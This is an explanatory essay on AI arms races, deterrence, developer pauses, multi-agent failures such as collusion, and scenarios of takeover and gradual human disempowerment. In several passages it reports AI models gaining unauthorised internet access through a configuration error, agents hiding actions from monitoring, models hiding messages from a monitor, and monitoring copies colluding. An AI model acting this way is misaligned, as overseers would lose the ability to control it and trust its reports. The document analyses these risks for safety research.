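Some American commentators want the United States to race China to superintelligence through a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this would defeat its own purpose. They accept the proposal's two assumptions, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both hold, they argue, a racing state would have to overcome three dangers.

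One risk of a race to superintelligence is war, because a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. It would have less reason to attack if its spies could steal the work, but then the leader would lose its advantage. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid an attack. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no need to race them. It might hide the project, but the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might expect to win, but this would require a race so close that nobody had time for caution.

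Another danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage would probably require sudden progress, because rivals could match or stop slow progress. Sudden progress leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and an AI that could defeat any foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. The last danger is a coup at home by the few people who control the AI, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

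The argument shows that winning would be dangerous, but a government might still think losing would be worse. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it decides to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

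Katzke and Futerman reply that China's decision depends partly on what it expects the United States to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by revising the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of two states. The numbers are illustrative, and only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

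| Outcome for one state | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the supporters' numbers, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Katzke and Futerman's numbers describe a *trust dilemma*, in which each state does best by copying the other. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will (10*p* > 2*p* + 1 − *p*, where *p* is that chance). This threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, it would be one half.

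Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because faster development hurts safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. They lower the value of racing alone because winning might not bring dominance. To dominate, a state could need an AI many levels better than its rival's, and the rival could steal the model or sabotage the project before the state got that far ahead.

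On their revised numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other state races. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They did not think the United States and China were in such a race in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between the two countries, and developers were publishing many of their best models. A government could therefore start a race by declaring that one was already under way.

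An AI race is multipolar while it lasts, but it ends in a unipolar world if winning brings the dominance the racers expect. The winner would then be relying on an AI built under pressure to cut corners. Its rivals would also have the most reason to attack just before it won, while they still could.

### Deterrence between AI powers

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), in which states use the threat of attack to prevent a race. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise it, a state that tried to build a superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project, first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks, and by bombing data centres only as a last resort. If every power expected this, none would try, and the world would stay multipolar. The proposal relies on the same threat that Katzke and Futerman fear could start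 a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time but doubt that it would last. An attack on a data centre doesn't destroy what researchers know about algorithms and chips. As these improve, a state could eventually build a dangerous AI without a large data centre that others could attack.

Deterrence could also lead to the war it is supposed to prevent. If developers became good at stopping spies and hackers, a government's only remaining option would be missiles, and it might fire them at a data centre it had wrongly identified. The threat works only if everyone knows where the limit is and believes that the others will enforce it. Abecassis, Rehman and colleagues, and Wildeford and Delaney have also published critical analyses of the plan.

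Another objection, from Ying, is that a long stand-off could make misalignment more likely, because each side would want AI systems that were good at gaining power over a strong opponent. But researchers would also have more time to solve the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim to know which effect would be larger, or whether deterrence carries a higher risk of nuclear war than a race does.

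Both pairs of critics prefer an agreement that states can verify over racing. Katzke and Futerman note that verification has worked best when inspectors could easily tell the banned activity from civilian ones and the economy did not depend on what was banned. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. This seems doubtful if companies develop superintelligence by gradually improving the models they sell, in the data centres that serve their customers.

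### Accidents with one developer or several

A developer with no competitors could still cause a disaster by accident. The Soviet nuclear industry had no domestic competitors when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out such accidents because it assumes that any team willing to be slow can choose complete safety. A sole developer in the model would therefore never cause a disaster.

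A sole developer is also a single point of failure. Its customers have no other supplier, so they can't pressure it to accept an inspection. As with coups in several countries, having more developers makes it more likely that at least one has an accident but less likely that all of them do. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, independent of the others. With five developers, the chance of at least one accident rises to about 23 percent, but all five would have one in the same year only about once in three million years.

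Shared suppliers can remove most of this protection. If a contractor to all five had a 1 percent chance each year of making a mistake that caused an accident at every one of them, all five would fail together about once a century. In 2026, security breaches during tests of AI models at Meta and at Google both involved Irregular, a contractor that specialises in such tests. This doesn't show that Irregular was at fault or that the breaches had the same cause, but a mistake in its methods could have affected both companies even though they are competitors.

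Developers also rely on the same software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many common web programs use. The flaw could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed it in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so anyone using the published version was still exposed.

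Outside inspectors can catch some problems that an organisation misses. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the inspectors have not verified this.

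### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is some evidence of how developers behave in a close race. A team in Armstrong and colleagues' model would do much the same, since it can be careful only if it is ahead.

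Many of the people building the systems describe the same pressure. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace for everyone. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development on 12 September, within nine hours of one another.

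Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had AI agents attack its own defences during the pause, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

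Anthropic announced a longer delay the same day. It would start the main training of its next model in January, at least six weeks late, to improve security and alignment. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that competition can also produce a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

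Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic is giving up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn. The newsletter still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had told investors about a delay in October and a false statement to them would carry legal risks.

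METR's review of Anthropic's internal data gives another reason for caution. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, Anthropic could delay one model and still be moving faster than it used to.

The pauses are evidence against the simplest idea of a race to the bottom, in which nobody ever gives up speed for safety. They don't contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the leader in that model does spend its lead on safety. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month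 lead over China. The evidence would be stronger if a company paused even though it expected to lose first place. OpenAI's pause lasted only 11 days, and it followed an incident that the company could hardly have ignored.

Both companies now want rules that also apply to their competitors. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It has begun publishing its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text, and hopes the industry will use it to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams often take more risks when they can see how close the race is, so publishing such figures could increase the danger. The figures are more likely to help if they trigger a rule that binds all developers.

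The companies may not be legally allowed to agree on such a rule among themselves. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that the authorities could treat a joint slowdown as collusion, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject.

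The same report quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objecting that large companies could absorb the costs of such rules but small ones could not. If he is right, the law might slow the race partly by leaving fewer companies in it. Having fewer companies usually reduces the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it would also concentrate power.

An American law would not bind China, and this matters more the longer the slowdown must last. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts such things more than he argues for them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. Lifland would have the United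 States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. America's lead would then limit how cautious it could be, as the leading team's lead does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

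## Interaction among many AI systems

Developers mostly test their models one at a time. After release, a model interacts with other companies' models, and systems that each passed every test can still do harm together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how this can happen. It leaves out any risk that a single system could pose in essentially the same way. The risks it covers depend mainly on the number of AI systems, though it also matters whether those systems have one owner or several.

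### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure by the AIs' goals and whether people want the AIs to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, AIs with the same goal fail to reach it because their choices are incompatible. For example, two self-driving cars can clear a path for an ambulance only if both pull over to the same side. The numbers are each car's gain, with the first car's listed first.

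| | Second car pulls left | Second car pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| First car pulls left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First car pulls right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither side of the road is better in itself, so even a perfect driver can't work out alone which side to use. Drivers need to communicate, follow a convention or make a good guess about what the others will do.

In *conflict*, AIs with partly different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. This is broader than the everyday meaning. It covers war, but also two AIs that manage rival fishing fleets and overfish the lake they share.

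| | Second fleet limits its catch | Second fleet takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| First fleet limits its catch | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First fleet takes all it can | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both fleets take all they can and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Only this result counts as conflict under the definition. If one fleet exploits the other's restraint, the result may be unfair, but no change would help the loser without making the winner worse off.

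*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, usually because it harms a third party. In this example, two AIs set prices for competing petrol stations, and the third number is what their customers gain.

| | Second station charges a high price | Second station charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| First station charges a high price | 3, 3, customers 0 | 0, 4, customers 3 |
| First station charges a low price | 4, 0, customers 3 | 1, 1, customers 6 |

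The numbers are the same for the stations as for the fleets. The same restraint that saves the lake leads the stations to overcharge drivers, so a developer who trained AIs to cooperate whenever both would gain might reduce conflict but also encourage collusion. Safety methods that use one AI to check another have the same problem, because they work only if the two AIs don't cooperate against the people relying on them.

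### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that can lead AIs into these failures. They say that the factors overlap and that there may be others.

- *Information asymmetries:* One AI knows something another doesn't, and may gain by hiding it. A buyer may refuse a good used car because the seller of a bad one would praise it just as warmly.
- *Network effects:* A small fault spreads from system to system. Researchers have shown that a single doctored image can spread malicious instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents. Agents built on the same few models may also share weaknesses.
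- *Selection pressures:* Training and customers' choices favour some traits over others. If developers score agents by how badly they beat their opponents, they may end up with aggressive or deceptive ones.
- *Destabilising dynamics:* Systems that keep adapting to one another can go round in cycles, become unpredictable or change abruptly.
- *Commitment and trust:* AIs may miss good deals because neither can rely on the other's promise. A way of making promises binding would help, but it would make threats binding too.
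- *Emergent agency:* A group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has, as a termite colony can build a mound and a single termite can't.
- *Multi-agent security:* Attackers can combine systems, or use one to infect others. In one experiment, researchers asked AI models to write software with security holes. Individual models succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. When a capable, well-guarded model did the difficult but innocent parts and a weaker model without safeguards did the rest, they succeeded 43 percent of the time.

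Emergent agency had the least evidence. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of it among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is arguably such a case, because OpenAI's agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

### The flash crash

Even simple programs can destabilise one another. In 2011, two Amazon sellers used programs that each set a price based on the other's, and the price of a biology textbook rose to about $24 million. Suppose one program always charges 25 percent more than its rival, and the rival always charges 1 percent less than the first. Each round multiplies both prices by about 1.24, so a $50 book costs over $1 million after 47 rounds. Either program would be harmless if its competitor kept a fixed price.

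The most famous case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Programs that buy and sell faster than people can follow pushed trading volume to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before.

The cause of the crash is still disputed. Hammond and colleagues use the crash as their best-known example of trading programs caught in a feedback loop. But they report that more recent studies concluded that high-frequency programs did not cause it, though they probably contributed by exploiting temporary market imbalances. The crash is therefore better evidence that fast programs can worsen a shock than that they can create one. These programs were also much simpler than today's AI agents, which could be better at spotting a runaway price or could react to it less predictably.

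A temporary halt to trading gave people time to step in, and Hammond and colleagues suggest requiring similar pauses wherever AI systems interact in dangerous settings. Pausing is easier on a stock exchange, which can stop everyone at once, than between armies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons and have promised to answer any attack with annihilation. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and the war that follows kills everyone. The outcome in his story is the same whether a machine launches the weapons or a person does so because of the machine's false report.

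### Experiments with groups of agents

Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with a version of the ambulance problem. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they took to require pulling left. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described each road scene to both. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. Each specialised copy followed its own rules, so testing either one alone might not have revealed the problem.

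Another of their experiments measured how errors accumulate. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article eight times in a row in different styles, such as a humorous version or one for teenagers, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. It got about 96 percent right at first and under 60 percent after the eighth rewrite. The average loss was only about 6 percent per rewrite, which an editor checking one step might accept. But the test counts omitted facts the same as wrong ones, so it may overstate how much falsehood would spread.

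In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested how groups of AI agents manage shared resources by having them fish in a lake, graze animals on a common pasture or limit pollution. Of the 15 language models they tried, the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of its runs.

The result of such games can depend heavily on the model. In another 2024 experiment, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a repeated game in which each agent gained by being selfish, but the whole group did better if everyone cooperated. Successful strategies passed to the next generation of agents. Groups of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 started at around 70 percent and declined, and Google's Gemini was often below 60. A group that mixed models might behave differently from any of these.

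The evidence on pricing comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt automatic pricing programs in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 28 percent where two stations competed, and by 9 percent across all markets with any competition. Pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage. For example, a 28 percent rise in a margin of 10 cents a litre adds less than 3 cents to the price. Assad and colleagues inferred collusion from these margins, not from any message between the programs. Better predictions of demand might explain part of the increase, but they less easily explain why it was largest where collusion required the cooperation of only one rival.

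The language models in all these experiments are several generations old, and newer ones may coordinate better. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. But the same skill could make collusion worse. When researchers asked models to hide a message in ordinary text from an equally capable monitor, GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 percent of the time, and GPT-4 succeeded 26 percent of the time.

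### The Production Web

Harm from interaction can also build up over years, without a crash or a war. In Critch's *Production Web* scenario, competing firms sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that use it decide faster, and the others fall behind. Automated companies in construction, raw materials, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, until they can operate together without anyone else. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can easily prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people are certain that the companies no longer serve them, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

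Critch tells three versions of this story. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in one and after them in another. In the third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, and stricter countries have to relax their rules or decline. Competition to produce more leads to the same outcome in all three.

Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead the way, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, if one company in the Production Web refused to automate, a competitor would take its customers. Critch therefore thinks it is arguably necessary both to reduce the pressure to compete and to build AIs that care about keeping people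 in charge.

His faster version, the *Flash Economy*, takes little more than a year. A company releases free software for automated organisations that arrange business deals and keep a share of the profit. By day 60 there are dozens of these organisations, and by day 150 they have agreements with almost every major company. They give people free houses and food, which makes them hard to oppose. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more a day. At that rate, one factory could become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials.

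The three organisations avoid a war by agreeing to divide the planet among themselves, but people have no part in the agreement and still die out. Critch thinks a single AI could also build such factories, but considers them more likely where several compete, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. They think these institutions serve people fairly well partly because the institutions depend on people to function, and that AI could remove this dependence.

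In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Companies need people to make things and to buy them. If AI did the work, wages would disappear, and companies would increasingly produce what the remaining buyers wanted. Some of those buyers might be AIs.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that depend on oil revenue can give their citizens less attention, and a state that depended on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Norway is one exception, since it remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions and its people still work and pay taxes.

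Culture depends on people in a similar way. An ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them, which limits how harmful it can become. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even if few people survived to believe it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because the economy no longer produces what they need.

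Attempts to repair one institution can weaken people's position in another. If wages disappeared, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their profits lobbying against the tax. People might see this happening and still fail to stop it, because any country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind those that didn't.

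Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but don't estimate it. They quote Critch's personal judgement, made in 2024, that there was a 50 percent chance humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing power. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. For example, years of fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs might leave a government so distrusted that it could not survive a long blackout. Researchers usually study existential risk separately from the everyday harms of AI, such as misinformation and surveillance. Kasirzadeh uses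 the idea of accumulative risk to connect the two.

Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it doesn't need a final shock. The economy might look healthy throughout, so anyone watching only for mounting damage could miss it. Chin treats the two together as gradual loss of control. Because no single model is the cause, Chin expects much of prevention to involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still afford what they need.

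*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these gradual accounts all assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is harder to defend for accumulative risk. A society too fragile to survive a blackout might also be unable to keep building data centres, so AI progress could stall before the final collapse.

### Would loyal AIs prevent it?

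An obvious reply to all these stories is that AIs aligned with their owners would warn them if they could see that the owners were about to lose control, and that millions of such AIs might negotiate a way out much faster than diplomats could.

But a warning doesn't change the incentives. The owners of the two fishing fleets may already know that they are emptying the lake, and each still does better by fishing. They need an agreement that both will keep. As Hammond and colleagues accept, AIs could help by finding compromises, mediating and checking that everyone complies. The same AIs could also help their owners cheat. Kulveit and colleagues propose loyal AI representatives as one remedy, but argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough.

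The Production Web is a poor test of this disagreement because its AIs are not clearly loyal to the shareholders. Critch gives his companies objectives that emerged from training and nobody fully understands. If the AIs did what the shareholders wanted, the shareholders could spend some of the profits on food and clean water.

Owners who spend some of their companies' income on keeping people alive might lose ground to competitors that reinvest everything. The loss could be small, though. Suppose most companies reinvest 99 percent of their income, one reinvests 95 percent, and all earn the same return. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the more generous company still has about 69 percent of its original share. If it reinvested only half its income, it would have about 1 percent of that share. Keeping people alive would probably take a small part of such a rich economy, so the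 owners could afford it for a long time.

This is some reassurance for owners, provided they can keep their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who own nothing and can no longer sell their labour have much less reason to be reassured. Loyal AIs would make it unlikely that shareholders starved while they owned factories, but most people could still lose their bargaining power.

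### When AIs would fight instead of bargaining

Loyal AIs could also fight one another on their owners' behalf. The two obstacles to bargaining that Fearon identified, hidden information and promises that nobody can trust, would apply to them too.

Suppose two AIs dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The first AI doesn't know whether its rival is strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. A strong rival expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will accept nothing less. A weak one expects 30 − 10 = 20, so it will accept 20. If the first AI offers 60, it avoids a war and keeps 40. If it offers only 20, it keeps 80 when the rival is weak, but when the rival is strong it has to fight and expects only 30 − 10 = 20. If both possibilities are equally likely, the low offer is worth 50 on average, so the first AI makes it and accepts an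 even chance of war. It would make the low offer whenever the chance that its rival was strong was below two thirds.

The strong rival can't prevent the war by announcing its strength, because a weak one would say the same. More intelligence alone doesn't solve this, since the problem comes from the incentive to bluff. AIs may have an option that people lack, because another AI could inspect their code or run it as a simulation. If strong rivals could prove their strength, silence would signal weakness and the gamble would disappear. Hammond and colleagues consider such methods promising but note that no one has yet found practical uses for them. An AI might also refuse an inspection that could reveal how to attack it.

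Two AIs that hide nothing from each other may still fight if one cannot credibly promise to keep a deal. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. They are equally strong today, but one of them will have an 80 percent chance of winning a war next year. It offers to share equally forever. Next year, however, it could demand nearly everything, because its rival would expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from a war. The rival expects 50 − 10 = 40 from attacking now, so it attacks, though both would have preferred a lasting equal split. Some historians explain Germany's part in the First World War in a similar way, since Russia was growing stronger and could not credibly promise not to expand.

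An AI that could bind itself to a promise would solve this problem, but it could also bind itself to a threat. A ransomware gang, for instance, would collect more money if its victims could be sure of getting their files back. Two AIs might also rush to commit themselves first. If each had irrevocably refused to accept less than 60 percent of whatever they were dividing, they would have to fight even if both would otherwise have settled for half.

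The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch its nuclear weapons if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. Such a threat deters best when nobody can call it off, but that also makes a false alarm more dangerous. Leaving a person in charge is only a partial safeguard. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to overrule it, but they trusted the system.

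Some evidence also suggests that language models escalate conflicts too readily. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had AI agents run eight imaginary countries. All five language models they tested escalated in some form, even when the scenario began neutrally and peaceful options were available. The agents had nothing real to lose, so the study is better evidence of the danger of taking military advice from such models than of how often AIs with interests of their own would go to war.

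### Many copies under one owner

If one AI or its controller dominated the world, conflict between rival owners would mostly end, but the dominant system would probably still consist of many agents. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination is most likely when a single owner uses several agents for one job, perhaps because it is too complex for a single agent. Developers already have this problem. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a 2025 study that examined 1,600 records of language-model agents working in teams and identified 14 ways the teams fail.

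Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than unrelated AIs. If two copies ran the fishing fleets, each could reason that the other would make the same choice, so limiting its catch would bring a payoff of 3 and overfishing only 1. But a copy assigned to monitor another could reason the same way and keep quiet about the other's misconduct.

A single owner can, however, stop every agent without anyone else's consent, as OpenAI could in July 2026. This helps only if the owner notices the problem in time and can manage without the agents while they are switched off.

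Slow displacement could also happen without rivals. Competition is the main force in the Production Web, and a world government would not have to automate to keep up with anyone. But Kulveit and colleagues say governments might also replace people because AI officials would be cheaper and more obedient. A world government that needed no workers, soldiers or taxpayers would have little reason to listen to its citizens, and they would have no other country to move to.

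The rulers could lose control in turn. They might keep the right to decide everything while relying on AI systems to report what was happening, draft their orders and check that the other systems had carried them out. If they noticed this early enough, they could take back some of the work without falling behind a competitor, but nobody outside the government could make them do it.

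## Whether one dominant AI or many would be safer

A world government without rivals would have nobody to race or fight, but nobody could stop it from making a permanent mistake. Several rival powers could correct one another's mistakes, but they might destroy one another first. Neither arrangement has existed with AI this powerful, so the evidence on which is safer is mostly expert opinion, given in answer to a slightly different question.

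### Expert ratings

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT database. It used the *Delphi* method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

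The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this first assuming that nobody took new precautions against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for five of the risks.

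| Risk | No new precautions (95% interval) | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

The broad category "dangerous capabilities" covers AI that is good at deception, hacking or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or a malfunction. Without new precautions, multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe. With precautions, the experts gave them an average chance of catastrophe between 5 and 10 percent.

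Precautions lowered the figure for competitive dynamics by about 10 points but the figure for power centralisation by only about 7, even though power centralisation started higher and, as Saeri and colleagues note, higher-rated risks had more room to fall. One expert suggested that the companies developing AI are also best placed to profit from it, so their advantage reinforces itself.

The difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. Different people rated the two risks (80 claimed expertise in power centralisation and 68 in competitive dynamics), and they may have imagined different precautions. All the percentages may also be too high. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, though the threshold for a catastrophe was much higher, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge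 that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer such a survey.

### What the surveys did not ask

Comparing the study's ratings for power centralisation and competitive dynamics doesn't show that many powers are safer than one, even though the first sounds like the main danger of a unipolar world and the second like the main danger of a multipolar one. Experts in the study didn't rate the risks separately for each kind of world, so each rating combines the chance that a situation arises with the harm it would do.

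For example, an expert could rate power centralisation at 18 percent by thinking that extreme concentration has a 20 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 90 percent chance of being catastrophic. Another could reach the same rating by thinking it has a 90 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20 percent chance of being catastrophic. Although their ratings are the same, the first expert has a much stronger reason than the second to avoid a unipolar world.

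The experts' comments suggest that they had different scenarios in mind. One expected many narrow AIs rather than a single superintelligence in the next five years, and so gave less extreme ratings for misalignment. Another was less worried about the first AGI than about many such systems coordinating faster than people could follow. A third considered interactions among AIs mostly a catalyst for other risks.

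The scale of harm is also too coarse for this comparison. It puts a permanent worldwide dictatorship in the same category as a $100 billion loss, although the world could recover from the loss, and the dictatorship is perhaps the worst thing a human-controlled singleton could produce.

An older survey, conducted in 2021 by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett, comes closer to the question. It asked researchers in AI safety and governance how likely various explanations would be if AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, the researchers gave 16 percent to a takeover by a single superintelligent AI and 34 percent to Christiano's two scenarios with many AIs (18 percent to the first and 16 percent to the second). They gave 26 percent to war and misuse combined, and 25 percent to other explanations.

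Takeovers by many AIs therefore received about twice the share of takeovers by one (34 percent compared with 16 percent), but this could be because the researchers thought a multipolar world more likely. If they gave a unipolar world a 20 percent chance and a multipolar world an 80 percent chance, the risk of takeover would be almost twice as high in the unipolar world (16 ÷ 20 compared with 34 ÷ 80). If they thought the two worlds equally likely, the risk would be about half as high in the unipolar world. The published averages are consistent with both assumptions, so we can't tell from them which world the researchers thought was riskier.

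*Expert Survey* (2025) asked about research priorities, and work on interactions among AI systems consistently ranked highly. This ranking doesn't show whether one dominant AI or many would be safer either, because the experts scored each topic by its importance multiplied by how easy it would be to make progress. Researchers could get a direct answer by asking each expert for two risk estimates, one assuming a single dominant AI and one assuming several. Neither the Delphi study nor the 2021 survey reports such estimates.

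### Why many might be safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour many AIs, because some might be aligned and people could join coalitions with the rest. But they also say that if the AIs fought one another for long enough, humanity might die as a bystander, even with many AIs on its side. In that case, a single gamble on one dominant AI might be safer than repeated wars.

How often such wars would have to happen for one dominant AI to be safer depends on how likely that AI is to be aligned. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, in which case people are safe for good, while many AIs would keep people safe except for a 1 percent chance each year of a war that kills everyone. People would then be more likely to be alive in the world with many AIs for the first 229 years. If the dominant AI had a 90 percent chance of being aligned, that advantage would last only about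 ten years.

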